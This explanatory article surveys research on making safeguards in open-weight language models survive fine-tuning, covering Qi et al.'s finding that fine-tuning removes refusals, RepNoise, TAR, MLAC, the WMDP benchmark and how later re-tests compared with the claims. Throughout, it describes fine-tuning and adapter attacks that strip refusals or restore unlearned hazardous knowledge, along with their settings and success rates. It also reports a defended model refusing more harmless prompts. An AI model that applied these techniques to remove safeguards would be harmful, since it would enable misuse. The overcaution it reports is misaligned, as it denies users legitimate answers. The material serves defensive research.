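# Forecasts that open-weight language models could be given safeguards that survive fine-tuning

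## Why fine-tuning removes ordinary safeguards, and what a durable one would have to do

An open-weight language model is an AI text system whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before release, developers usually train such models to decline harmful requests, but researchers have known since 2023 that brief further training undoes this. In 2024 several groups published methods for making safeguards survive further training, including Representation Noising (RepNoise) in May and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in August. Some researchers and policymakers hoped that the problem would be solved. Independent re-tests of both methods appeared that December.

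### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It predicts each token through a long calculation that uses fixed numbers called parameters, or weights, usually billions of them. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, a computer adjusts the weights using an enormous body of text, and the model acquires most of its knowledge. A company can then keep the weights private and sell access to the model through its own servers, or it can release them as a set of files. Anyone who has those files has the whole model.

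Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Suppose the dataset pairs requests x with desired answers y. Fine-tuning then looks for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ that makes the desired answers more probable:

minimise over Δθ: Σ −log p(y | x; θ + Δθ)

The computer approaches the minimum in steps. In each fine-tuning step, it takes a batch of examples, calculates which way to move each weight to make the answers in them more likely, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answers are good, so the same procedure can train the same model to refuse or comply, depending on the answers in the examples.

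Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu and colleagues, in *LoRA* (2021), reduced the requirement by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, called adapters, in each layer. A weight matrix with n rows and m columns holds n × m numbers. Its adapter is the product of two thin matrices, of sizes n × r and r × m, so it has only r × (n + m) numbers to train. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, the example sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), that is about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters 10,000-fold and the memory requirement to a third, and the results matched or exceeded those of full fine-tuning. Anyone who wants to change a downloaded model can use either method, so a safeguard has to withstand both.

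Refusal training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which updates the model based on people's preferences between answers. This changes how the model responds to requests but leaves in place what it learned in pretraining. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), say fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay as they were. A little more fine-tuning on a relevant task then brings the hidden abilities back.

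### Why outside controls do not help

Companies that serve closed models supplement refusal training with filters on requests and answers, software that looks for patterns of misuse, and staff who verify customers and close accounts. These safeguards depend on the model running on the company's own machines. Someone who has downloaded a model chooses which programs run with it and can leave out the filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say such tools are worth releasing with a model but trivial for its users to disable. There is also no account to ban, and generally nobody can monitor use centrally.

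Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count, because existing copies would keep working. Casper and colleagues also report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and have shared them. Any safeguard that protects an open-weight model after release therefore has to be in the weights, which users can edit.

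### The findings of 2023

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* how little fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst rating.

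Before fine-tuning, the rate of harmful responses was 0.3% for the Llama model and 1.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the rates to 50.0% and 88.8%, and took five steps for the Llama model. Fifty examples raised the Llama model's rate to 80.3%, and a hundred raised it no further. The developers had used thousands or even millions of data points to train the safeguards. The test instructions did not overlap with the fine-tuning examples, so the models had acquired a general readiness to comply. Qi and colleagues inferred that refusal training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

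Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards too, though less. The team fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The Llama model's harmfulness rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% and 12.1% respectively, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from about 5% to 31.8% and 23.9%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier refusal training as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

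A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can partly protect the model by mixing refusals into the customer's data. Adding a hundred refusals to the hundred harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the rate before fine-tuning. But nobody can require a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model to add refusals.

### What counts as durable

Refusal training is one of several safeguards a developer can build into a model's weights. Another is unlearning, training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. It uses a forget set, which contains the data the model should forget, and a retain set, on which its performance should not drop. A developer can also filter dangerous documents out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns from them.

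Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the weights, or if doing so is significantly harder than usual. The definition doesn't specify how much harder. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that introduced TAR, add that the model must remain useful, since a developer could otherwise get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. They also want the model to stay open to ordinary fine-tuning, which is much of the point of releasing weights. The same fine-tuning procedure therefore has to work when the dataset is about economics and fail when it is about pathogens. A 2026 essay on biological misuse, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, compares this to building a clock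 that a person with a full toolkit cannot set to one particular number.

How hard it is to build a durable safeguard depends on whom it should stop. In the average case, a well-meaning user fine-tunes a model for, say, a school tutoring service and weakens its refusals without noticing. The safeguard succeeds if this seldom happens. In the worst case, an adversary wants to remove the safeguard, can try again after each failure, and needs to succeed only once. According to the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, most people concerned with open-weight models want both kinds of protection but care chiefly about the second, because a single successful adversary may be enough for a catastrophe. A method that fails the worst-case test can still be worth having for the average case, provided that its developers say which case they mean.

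Worst-case claims need limits, and the same paper uses the certification of safes as an example of how to set them. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover longer attacks or explosives. The equivalent limits for a language model are set out in a threat model, which describes the data, computing power and methods the attacker has. Without one, a claim of durability covers every possible change to the weights, including those made by methods other than fine-tuning, such as pruning (deleting selected weights), and testers would have to try them all. A 15-minute delay is more useful for a safe than for a language model, because an alarm may bring the police to the safe, whereas an attacker who has downloaded a model works unobserved and can pass the altered copy on.

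### The attacker's budget

Casper and colleagues say that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the practical aim is to make this sufficiently onerous. Research on durable safeguards therefore usually assumes an attacker with limited compute. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and can change them at will, but only within a budget such as 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. They also assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the compute needed for pretraining, because that much compute could be used to train a model with no safeguards at all.

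That argument also implies a limit on what any safeguard can achieve. Once removing a safeguard costs more than training an equivalent model from scratch, making removal harder adds no protection. According to the 2026 essay, the real limit may be much lower, because pretraining uses huge amounts of text unrelated to the intended misuse, while an attacker who fine-tunes may need only the relevant text. The limit also falls over time as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve.

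### Three ways to measure resistance

Most papers report how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands before the unwanted behaviour or knowledge returns. This is easy to count, but steps vary in size, depending on how many examples are in a batch and how far each update moves the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) argue that the count also lacks a reliable baseline, so it cannot show whether the attacker taught the model something it had lost or uncovered something it still held. A defence that only slows fine-tuning will score well even if it removes none of the knowledge. The timing of the tests also matters. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) checks safety and general ability throughout the fine-tuning run, whereas earlier evaluations compared only the start and the end.

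*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* prefers a second measure, the cost of removing the safeguard. This is the number of fine-tuning steps multiplied by the price of each step, and it can be compared with an attacker's likely budget. It accounts for model size, because each step costs more on a larger model. However, it is hard to decide when to stop counting steps, because a safeguard weakens gradually and researchers disagree about how much recovered ability gives real help to an attacker.

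Neither measure deals with an attacker who tries many methods and keeps the best result. For that, testers report the worst score over a whole range of attacks. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, run nine kinds of attack on each model, with 40 trials of different settings for every kind. They score the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they are, and take the maximum:

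worst score = max H(attack, settings), over runs where U(attack, settings) ≥ 0.9 × U₀

Here H is the harmfulness score, U is the altered model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and U₀ is its score on that test before the attack. The condition excludes runs that leave a model willing to answer anything but too damaged to be useful. A maximum measures the worst case better than an average does, because an attacker will use whichever attack works. If 25 attacks achieve nothing and a twenty-sixth removes the safeguard completely, the average harmfulness score will still be low. The maximum covers only the attacks that testers tried, so it is a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

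### WMDP and the share of knowledge recovered

Harmfulness scores suit safeguards that work by refusal. For safeguards meant to remove knowledge, nearly all the research relies on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced it with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Tamirisa and colleagues used a version with 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and development cost more than $200,000. Each question offers four answers, so a model that scores near 25% is doing no better than random guessing and shows no knowledge of the subject.

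As the word "proxy" in its name indicates, the test measures dangerous knowledge indirectly. Publishing questions about truly dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the authors removed sensitive and export-controlled material and asked about knowledge that comes before the dangerous kind, borders on it or forms a component of it. They expected a model that had lost this surrounding expertise to have lost most of the dangerous knowledge too. In their interpretation, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. The multiple-choice format adds some uncertainty because a model can sometimes pick the right option from clues in how the answers are written. O'Brien and colleagues prepared subsets of the biology questions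 to reduce such shortcuts.

Because guessing earns 25%, raw WMDP scores make a poor guide to how much an attack has brought back. A better figure is the share of the lost knowledge recovered:

share recovered = (score after attack − 25) ÷ (undefended score − 25)

The share recovered is 0 for a model that still guesses after the attack and 1 for a model that answers as well as the undefended original. In the biology results of Tamirisa and colleagues, the undefended model scored 70.5%. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method from the team behind WMDP, scored 31.2% before fine-tuning attacks and averaged 64.9% after them. Guessing would score 25%, so the attacked model had 39.9 of the original's 45.5 points above chance, and the share recovered is 88%. For the TAR model, which averaged 35.2% after the attacks, it is 22%.

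Other papers define recovery differently, so their percentages are not interchangeable with these. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's, without subtracting the guessing level. By that measure, a model that knows nothing would show 35% recovery in this example, and the TAR model 50%. Unlike the simpler formula, though, their ratio allows for anything the attacker's data taught both models, because they put the original model through the same retraining before comparing. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) subtracts each unlearned model's own starting score, which leaves out whatever the unlearning failed to suppress. This gives 86% for the RMU figures. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) compares the points regained under two unlearning methods, and treats any starting score below 25% as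 25% so that a return to the guessing level does not count as recovered knowledge.

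## Training a model to resist fine-tuning: 2023 to August 2024

TAR and the small experiment that inspired it both use meta-learning, which prepares a model for later training. A typical meta-learning program simulates that training, measures how well the model does afterwards, and adjusts the starting weights so that the model does better in the next simulation. To defend a model, the developer reverses the goal, simulating an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusting the weights so that the fine-tuning achieves less. RepNoise scrambles the model's internal response to harmful text, without simulating attacks.

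### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out to make a pretrained model useless as a starting point for a chosen harmful task. They first posted the paper in November 2022 and presented it at a conference in August 2023. Their yardstick is a model with random weights, which is what an attacker would have to start from if no pretrained model were available:

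advantage = best score from θ − best score from θ_random

Both scores come after fine-tuning on the same number of examples of the harmful task, and "best" covers every fine-tuning method and setting that the attacker has the resources to try. A normal pretrained model has a large advantage because it can learn a new task from a few examples. A self-destructing model should have an advantage of zero or less on the harmful task and remain good at the tasks its developer wants.

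Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the computer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how well the copy performs the harmful task after each step, then changes the original weights to make that performance worse:

θ ← θ − η ∇( ℓ_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σ ℓ_harmful(θₖ) )

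Here θₖ is the copy after k steps. Each ℓ is a loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at a task. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest, and η sets how far to move. The update goes against the gradient, so it lowers the loss on the desired task and raises the loss on the harmful one, which has a minus sign in front of it. Without a desired task in the formula, the training could ruin the whole model. The outer loop also improves the simulated attacker by tuning its output layer and its learning rate, which sets how far each fine-tuning step moves the weights.

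When there are only two possible answers, a model trained to have a high loss can reach a very high one by always giving the wrong answer, which an attacker then only has to reverse. Henderson and colleagues dealt with this by letting the simulated attacker apply the best linear correction to the model's outputs before they measured the loss.

The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The model was supposed to keep recognising professions but become useless for identifying gender. With the original pronouns, even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender from ten examples, so the researchers changed them all to "they" and "their". After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, they gave an attacker 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings, and favoured the attacker by letting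 it pick the best attempt using the same data they scored it on. However many examples the attacker had, the model trained with MLAC learned to identify gender no better than a random one, and it could still classify professions.

The simulated attacks were essential. Training with 16 inner-loop steps was enough to keep performance on the harmful task near random against real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. With no inner steps and no output correction, MLAC reduces to an older technique that removes information about the harmful task from the model as it stands, and that technique had no visible effect on what the model could learn afterwards.

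The experiment covered one pair of tasks on one tiny model. Because MLAC trained directly on professions, the results do not show that a blocked model can still be fine-tuned for other harmless tasks. Henderson and colleagues left that question to later work, along with larger models and attackers who use adapters. A developer also has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data on it. They warned against overconfidence in the mechanism and expected attackers to find ways around some versions of it.

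### Representation Noising

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) objected that meta-learning can be hard to interpret and can take too much computation for large language models. Their method, RepNoise, instead changes the model's representations, the numbers each layer calculates from a text and passes to the next. Refusal training leaves the representations of harmful text in place, whereas RepNoise is meant to destroy the information in them so that fine-tuning has nothing usable to restore.

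They state this aim in terms of mutual information. If X is a text and Z is the model's representation of it, then

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the text and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. When I(X; Z) is zero, the representation reveals nothing about the text. Whatever the model writes next depends on Z, so it cannot contain more information about X than Z does. Rosati and colleagues also argue that minimising this quantity for harmful text minimises the chance that fine-tuning will reach harmful behaviour in a given number of steps. Their proof relies on a simplified description of training, which leaves out its randomness and one term about the shape of the loss. It motivates the method but does not guarantee that it will work.

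The loss that RepNoise minimises has three terms:

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on safe answers, which keeps the model working. The noise term measures the distance between the model's representations of harmful answers and random numbers from a normal distribution, so lowering it makes those representations look like noise. The ascent term is the prediction loss on harmful answers with a minus sign, so training raises that loss and makes those answers less likely. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

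Rosati and colleagues apply the noise and ascent terms at every layer. They exclude the question from both terms, because the harmful and safe answers share it and the model must still process it correctly to refuse it. When they removed either term, harmfulness after the strongest of three attacks was about as high as with no defence.

For the main experiment, they defended Llama-2-7b-chat using 10,000 harmful questions from the public dataset BeaverTails, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. The defence took just under two hours on four graphics processors. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. A classifier scored its answers to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model's average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack. The RepNoise model scored between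 0.08 and 0.13. For comparison, they also tried additional refusal training, which did not help.

These scores average a classifier's output, so 0.12 does not mean that the model refused 88% of the questions. As a check, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate some of the same answers from 1 to 5. The original model averaged 1.23. After the strongest of the six attacks, the undefended model averaged 4.27 and the RepNoise model 1.81, so the attack weakened the defence a little but mostly failed to undo it.

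In the main experiment the defender had trained on the same examples that the attacker used, which Rosati and colleagues describe as the best case for the defence. Other experiments made the attacker's examples progressively less like the defender's:

| Attacker's examples | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's own examples | 0.47–0.74 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Other examples from the same dataset | 0.35–0.76 | 0.08–0.12 |
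| A type of harm that the defender left out | 0.40–0.81 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Harmful questions from another source | not reported | 0.74 |
| Toxic passages to continue, instead of questions | 0.40–0.74 | 0.63–0.68 |

RepNoise worked on new examples and new types of harm within BeaverTails, but it failed on the questions that Qi and colleagues had written for their 2023 study, even though the two sets of questions are similar in kind. When the defence was extended with 230 of the Qi questions, the score after an attack with the remaining 100 was only 0.01. The method could therefore resist attacks using such questions once it had seen some of them, but a real defender does not know which examples an attacker will choose.

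Rosati and colleagues themselves warned that attackers could defeat RepNoise with higher learning rates and more data. At a learning rate above those in the main experiment, harmfulness rose to 0.74. The defence was also hard to build reliably. When they changed only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training, harmfulness after the strongest of the main attacks rose from about 0.1 to 0.75 with one new seed and 0.77 with another. Small changes to the defence's own learning rate, or a second pass through its data, could also ruin it.

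The model's ordinary abilities declined only slightly. Its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 46% to 45%, and it learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did. But it became more cautious. On a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request to define a bomb, the share it answered in full fell from 88% to 71%.

The evidence that RepNoise works by removing information is mixed. When the team froze the earliest layers during defence training, so that only later layers could change, the defence stopped working. Freezing a similar number of late layers made almost no difference. This fits the idea that the method changes how the model represents harmful text from the early layers onward, not only its output. The team also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless text from the model's representations alone.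 The classifier did significantly worse on a version of RepNoise with different loss weights than on the original model. On the version that produced the main results and resisted the attacks, its accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original model, which could be chance. That version therefore kept nearly all the information this classifier could use.

The team also defended several smaller models from the Qwen family. Some of the lowest harmfulness scores came from models in this group whose text became incoherent under attack. One of them at first refused a user's request about stealing corn from the roadside. After 500 fine-tuning steps, it produced only muddled phrases about corn. Such a model is useless to the attacker, but a low harmfulness score alone does not distinguish it from one that still writes fluently and refuses.

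### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues returned to simulated attacks and used them successfully on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters. TAR has two stages. The first installs an initial safeguard, which need not be durable. To remove dangerous knowledge, the team used their own method, random mapping, which assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model until its representations of forget-set text line up with these vectors. Its effect resembles that of RepNoise's noise term. Random mapping alone does not withstand fine-tuning attacks, which raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 27.3% to an average of 61.6%.

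The second stage makes the safeguard resistant. In the biology version, the computer repeats these steps 750 times:

1. It copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps. This is the inner loop. The attack is one of six, which combine three arrangements of training data with two learning rates.
2. At intervals along the way, it measures how far the copy is from what the defender wants, using forget-set text that the attack did not train on.
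3. It measures separately how well the original model is keeping its other abilities.
4. It changes the original weights to improve both measurements, and discards the copy. This is the outer loop.

The whole procedure is a search for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights that an attack produces from θ, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is still safe. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and general ability, and for biology they were 4 and 1. The retain loss has two parts:

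L_retain(θ) = average over x of [ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token of a retain-set text x. The second part penalises the squared distance between the model's representations of x, h_θ(x), and those it had at the end of the first stage, h_θ₀(x). Tamirisa and colleagues found that this penalty helped preserve general ability.

Solving the problem exactly would take too much computation. The outer loop has to know how a small change in the starting weights would alter the loss after the attack. If θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), where Δ is everything the attack changed, the exact answer is

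∇_θ L_TR(θ′) = (I + ∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_θ′ L_TR(θ′)

The matrix ∂Δ/∂θ describes how the attack would change if it began from slightly different weights. For this model it would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns. The usual shortcuts avoid writing it out, but they would still have to trace the calculation back through every fine-tuning step. TAR leaves the matrix out and treats Δ as a constant, which is known as a first-order approximation. It calculates which way to move the attacked weights to make them safer, then moves the original weights that way instead. The update therefore ignores how the attack would change in response. Other meta-learning methods use the same approximation to help models learn faster.

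Reusing each attack also reduces computation. A 64-step attack passes through the end points of all shorter attacks, so the computer can measure the loss at several points in a single run, for example at every fourth step. Even so, 750 rounds of 64 steps come to 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps, and the team used eight high-end graphics processors. They list the computation needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

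### Why maximising entropy worked

The objective does not specify L_TR, and MLAC used the negative of the attacker's own loss. For a language model, that loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The defender would then be trying to make p as low as possible after an attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this. Cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches zero, so training that maximises it can become unstable. They could prevent this with a cap. The second problem, which the cap did not solve, was that the model came to have a very high loss at the start of each simulated attack, but the attack brought it down within a few steps. The outer loop had made the attacker's starting point worse without making the later steps any less effective.

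They therefore maximised entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v, summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. With entropy in place of cross-entropy, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high through all 64 steps of the simulated attacks. The team describe the goal as flattening the attacker's loss curve at a high level, whereas cross-entropy had only raised its starting point.

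They support the choice of entropy with experiments and do not prove that it must work better. It may work better because it avoids a version of the loophole in MLAC. A model can have a high cross-entropy because it confidently predicts wrong tokens. It must still hold information about the right tokens to avoid them consistently, and a few fine-tuning steps may be enough to make it predict them instead. A model at maximum entropy gives every token the same probability, so its output contains no information about the right tokens for an attacker to exploit.

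A more direct comparison also favoured entropy. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B, with a cap on the loss. Biology accuracy after attacks was higher than with TAR, averaging 50.6%, and general knowledge fell further. In an October 2024 talk, Mantas Mazeika, one of the team, described their success with large language models as "crazy and surprising".

TAR's resistance lasted well beyond the 64-step attacks simulated in its training. In one attack with new biology text, the model stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss did not fall below 7 in 1,000 steps. The same attack overcame LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, in under 20 steps. Across repeated runs, the loss plateau was consistent for about 500 steps and varied more after that. Simulating longer attacks during training made the plateau longer and higher, so a developer can increase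 resistance by using more compute.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues corrected and retrained their models after the paper first came out, and the results below are from the February 2025 version. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards. Each attack lasted 500 steps, fewer than the 1,000 to 5,000 in the original threat model. The team varied the training data, the learning rate, the batch size and the algorithm that calculates each update, and repeated every attack three times. The table gives accuracy on WMDP before the attacks and average accuracy after them, for TAR and for the unlearning method RMU.

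| Subject | Undefended | RMU, before → after | TAR, before → after | Recovered, RMU | Recovered, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 88% | 22% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 92% | 9% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 80% | 17% |

The last two columns give the share of the lost knowledge recovered. The chemistry and cybersecurity percentages are imprecise because the undefended model scored only 21 to 23 points above guessing in those subjects, so a single point of accuracy changes the share by more than four percentage points. The difference between TAR and RMU is far larger than that in all three subjects. Three other unlearning methods did about as badly as RMU in biology, with averages between 61.3% and 66.0%.

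TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, excluding the subjects related to each safeguard, the biology version scored 54.7%, compared with 67.3% for the undefended model. The loss was 11.7 points for chemistry and 7.5 for cybersecurity, an average of 10.6 across the three. RMU lowered the score by less than two points in each case. Both stages of TAR contributed to the loss: in biology, random mapping alone lowered the score by 7.6 points, and the simulated attacks alone lowered it by 4.8. A developer can choose a milder version by setting λ_TR to 1 instead of 4. The model then scored 62.5% on MMLU, but its biology accuracy after attacks averaged 39.9%, which means the attacks recovered about a third of the lost accuracy.

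Testing the stages separately also showed that the first stage, random mapping, hides the knowledge and the second makes it hard to bring back. Without random mapping, accuracy after attacks was almost the same as for the full method (35.5%), but accuracy before attacks was 47.3%. Fine-tuning this version on biology text lowered its biology score by nearly 12 points.

TAR did much less for refusals. Here the inner loop trains the copy on harmful answers. The tamper-resistance loss comes from direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers, and it is low when the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to the harmful answer. By the end of training, the copies preferred the refusal in nearly every case throughout the simulated attacks.

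Tamirisa and colleagues then ran five attacks with 541 harmful exchanges from a different dataset. They tested the results with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with prompts designed to get past refusals. After the attacks, these prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama model. The near-perfect results in training had evidently not carried over to new data. The prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time against RepNoise, although that test used the older Llama-2-7B. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was more vulnerable than the ordinary model: the same prompts succeeded 31.4% of the time against it, compared with 14.7%. It also scored lower for conversation, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

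### The weaknesses that the team reported

Two of the 26 biology attacks trained adapters, and Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR did not withstand this kind of attack. TAR was also weaker at learning rates that the simulated attacks had not included. Such failures barely change the published average. If both adapter attacks had restored the undefended model's full 70.5%, the other 24 would have averaged 32.3%, about three points below the published figure. An attacker might well use adapters to save memory, without knowing that TAR was weak against them.

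The team expected later researchers to fix the adapter problem easily, because it had already fixed a different weakness. A two-phase attack, using both harmless and biology text, had broken earlier versions of TAR. When the team left this attack out of the simulated attacks, accuracy after attacks of this kind averaged 58.7%. When the team included it, that average fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. A developer can patch TAR against a known attack in this way. But TAR gave little protection against this attack until the team included it, and an attacker can look for others.

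Most of the test attacks also resembled the simulated ones in their training data. Twenty of the 26 biology attacks trained only on a dataset that the simulated attacks had also used, and two more trained only on harmless text. Two used biology text that was entirely new to the defence. The tests covered many ways of fine-tuning but little variation in the training data, which is the kind of variation where RepNoise had failed.

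Tamirisa and colleagues also found that when TAR kept dangerous knowledge suppressed after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low as well. With ordinary unlearning methods, general knowledge mostly survived. They consider the loss of general knowledge acceptable because they hold the attacker responsible for keeping the model useful during an attack. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics text worked as it should, raising its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP biology score by only two points. But an honest user whose data happened to include text like that in the forget set could end up with a model that performs poorly at everything.

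## What was predicted in 2024, and by whom

The boldest statements about durable safeguards in 2024 were claims about existing results, which anyone could check by repeating the experiments with different attacks. Forecasts of what later research would achieve were rarer and vaguer, and some researchers expressed only hopes, which later events could not prove wrong. Policy documents mentioned training that resists fine-tuning as one option among many, without assuming it would work.

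### The claims in the TAR paper

In the abstract of their August 2024 paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that adversaries could not remove TAR safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They tested up to 28 different attacks and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In a later version of the abstract, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds".

They also called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", although some people had considered it intractable because no method had yet given substantial protection. This claim is much weaker than the first, since it means only that research can make progress, and it could hold even if TAR itself failed. The team was far more confident in the abstract than in the appendix on limitations. In discussing their results, they wrote only that strong tamper resistance "may be possible". In the appendix, they wrote that it raises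 the initial costs for adversaries but "can eventually be circumvented", and they recommended it as a supplement to other measures because nobody can take back a released model.

According to the abstract, TAR also preserved the model's harmless abilities, which was generous given how much general knowledge the model lost.

The clearest forecast in the paper is that future work "could easily address" TAR's known weaknesses. The team's evidence was their own patch against the two-phase attack. In the 2024 figures, the patch lowered the average WMDP biology score over all 28 attacks by almost 19 points, about twice as much as in the corrected figures. One attack out of 28 could not account for such a large fall, so the patch apparently helped against many attacks it did not target, which was a reason for optimism at the time.

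### Remarks to the press and the public

Mantas Mazeika, one of the paper's lead authors, wanted to make a model's safeguards difficult enough to break that most adversaries would be deterred, Wired reported on 2 August (Knight, 2024, *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI*). This aim was more modest than the abstract's because it allowed for some adversaries succeeding. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, hoped that other researchers would develop increasingly robust safeguards.

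Knight also reported the views of two outside researchers. Peter Henderson, whose work on self-destructing models had inspired TAR, said the approach seemed to hold up well at scale. His own experiment had used a tiny model, and TAR worked on one more than a thousand times larger, with 8 billion parameters. That was still not large for the time, since Meta had just released an open-weight model with 405 billion. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, disagreed with the whole approach. She thought the right place to intervene was the training data, not the finished model.

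In October, Mazeika presented the work of Tamirisa and colleagues in a short talk. Mazeika explained that open-weight models spread the benefits of AI, reduce the concentration of power and speed up research, including safety research, but that releasing one makes it available to everyone, including terrorist groups. A durable safeguard would let developers keep the benefits without arming terrorists. Mazeika said the method "actually works", but also mentioned that it reduced general ability and that the refusal experiments were smaller in scale.

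Optimism about defending against a different kind of attack may have influenced expectations. In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #41* described a competition to make language models misbehave by prompting them. Models from the security company Gray Swan had resisted more than 10,000 attempts. The newsletter called this good evidence that making models robust to misuse was "more tractable than previously thought". It also noted that the competitors had no access to the weights, and that open-weight models face much stronger attacks, such as fine-tuning. The competition therefore did not support claims about durable safeguards, even though the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika and Hendrycks worked, used the same word for both problems.

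### What policymakers expected

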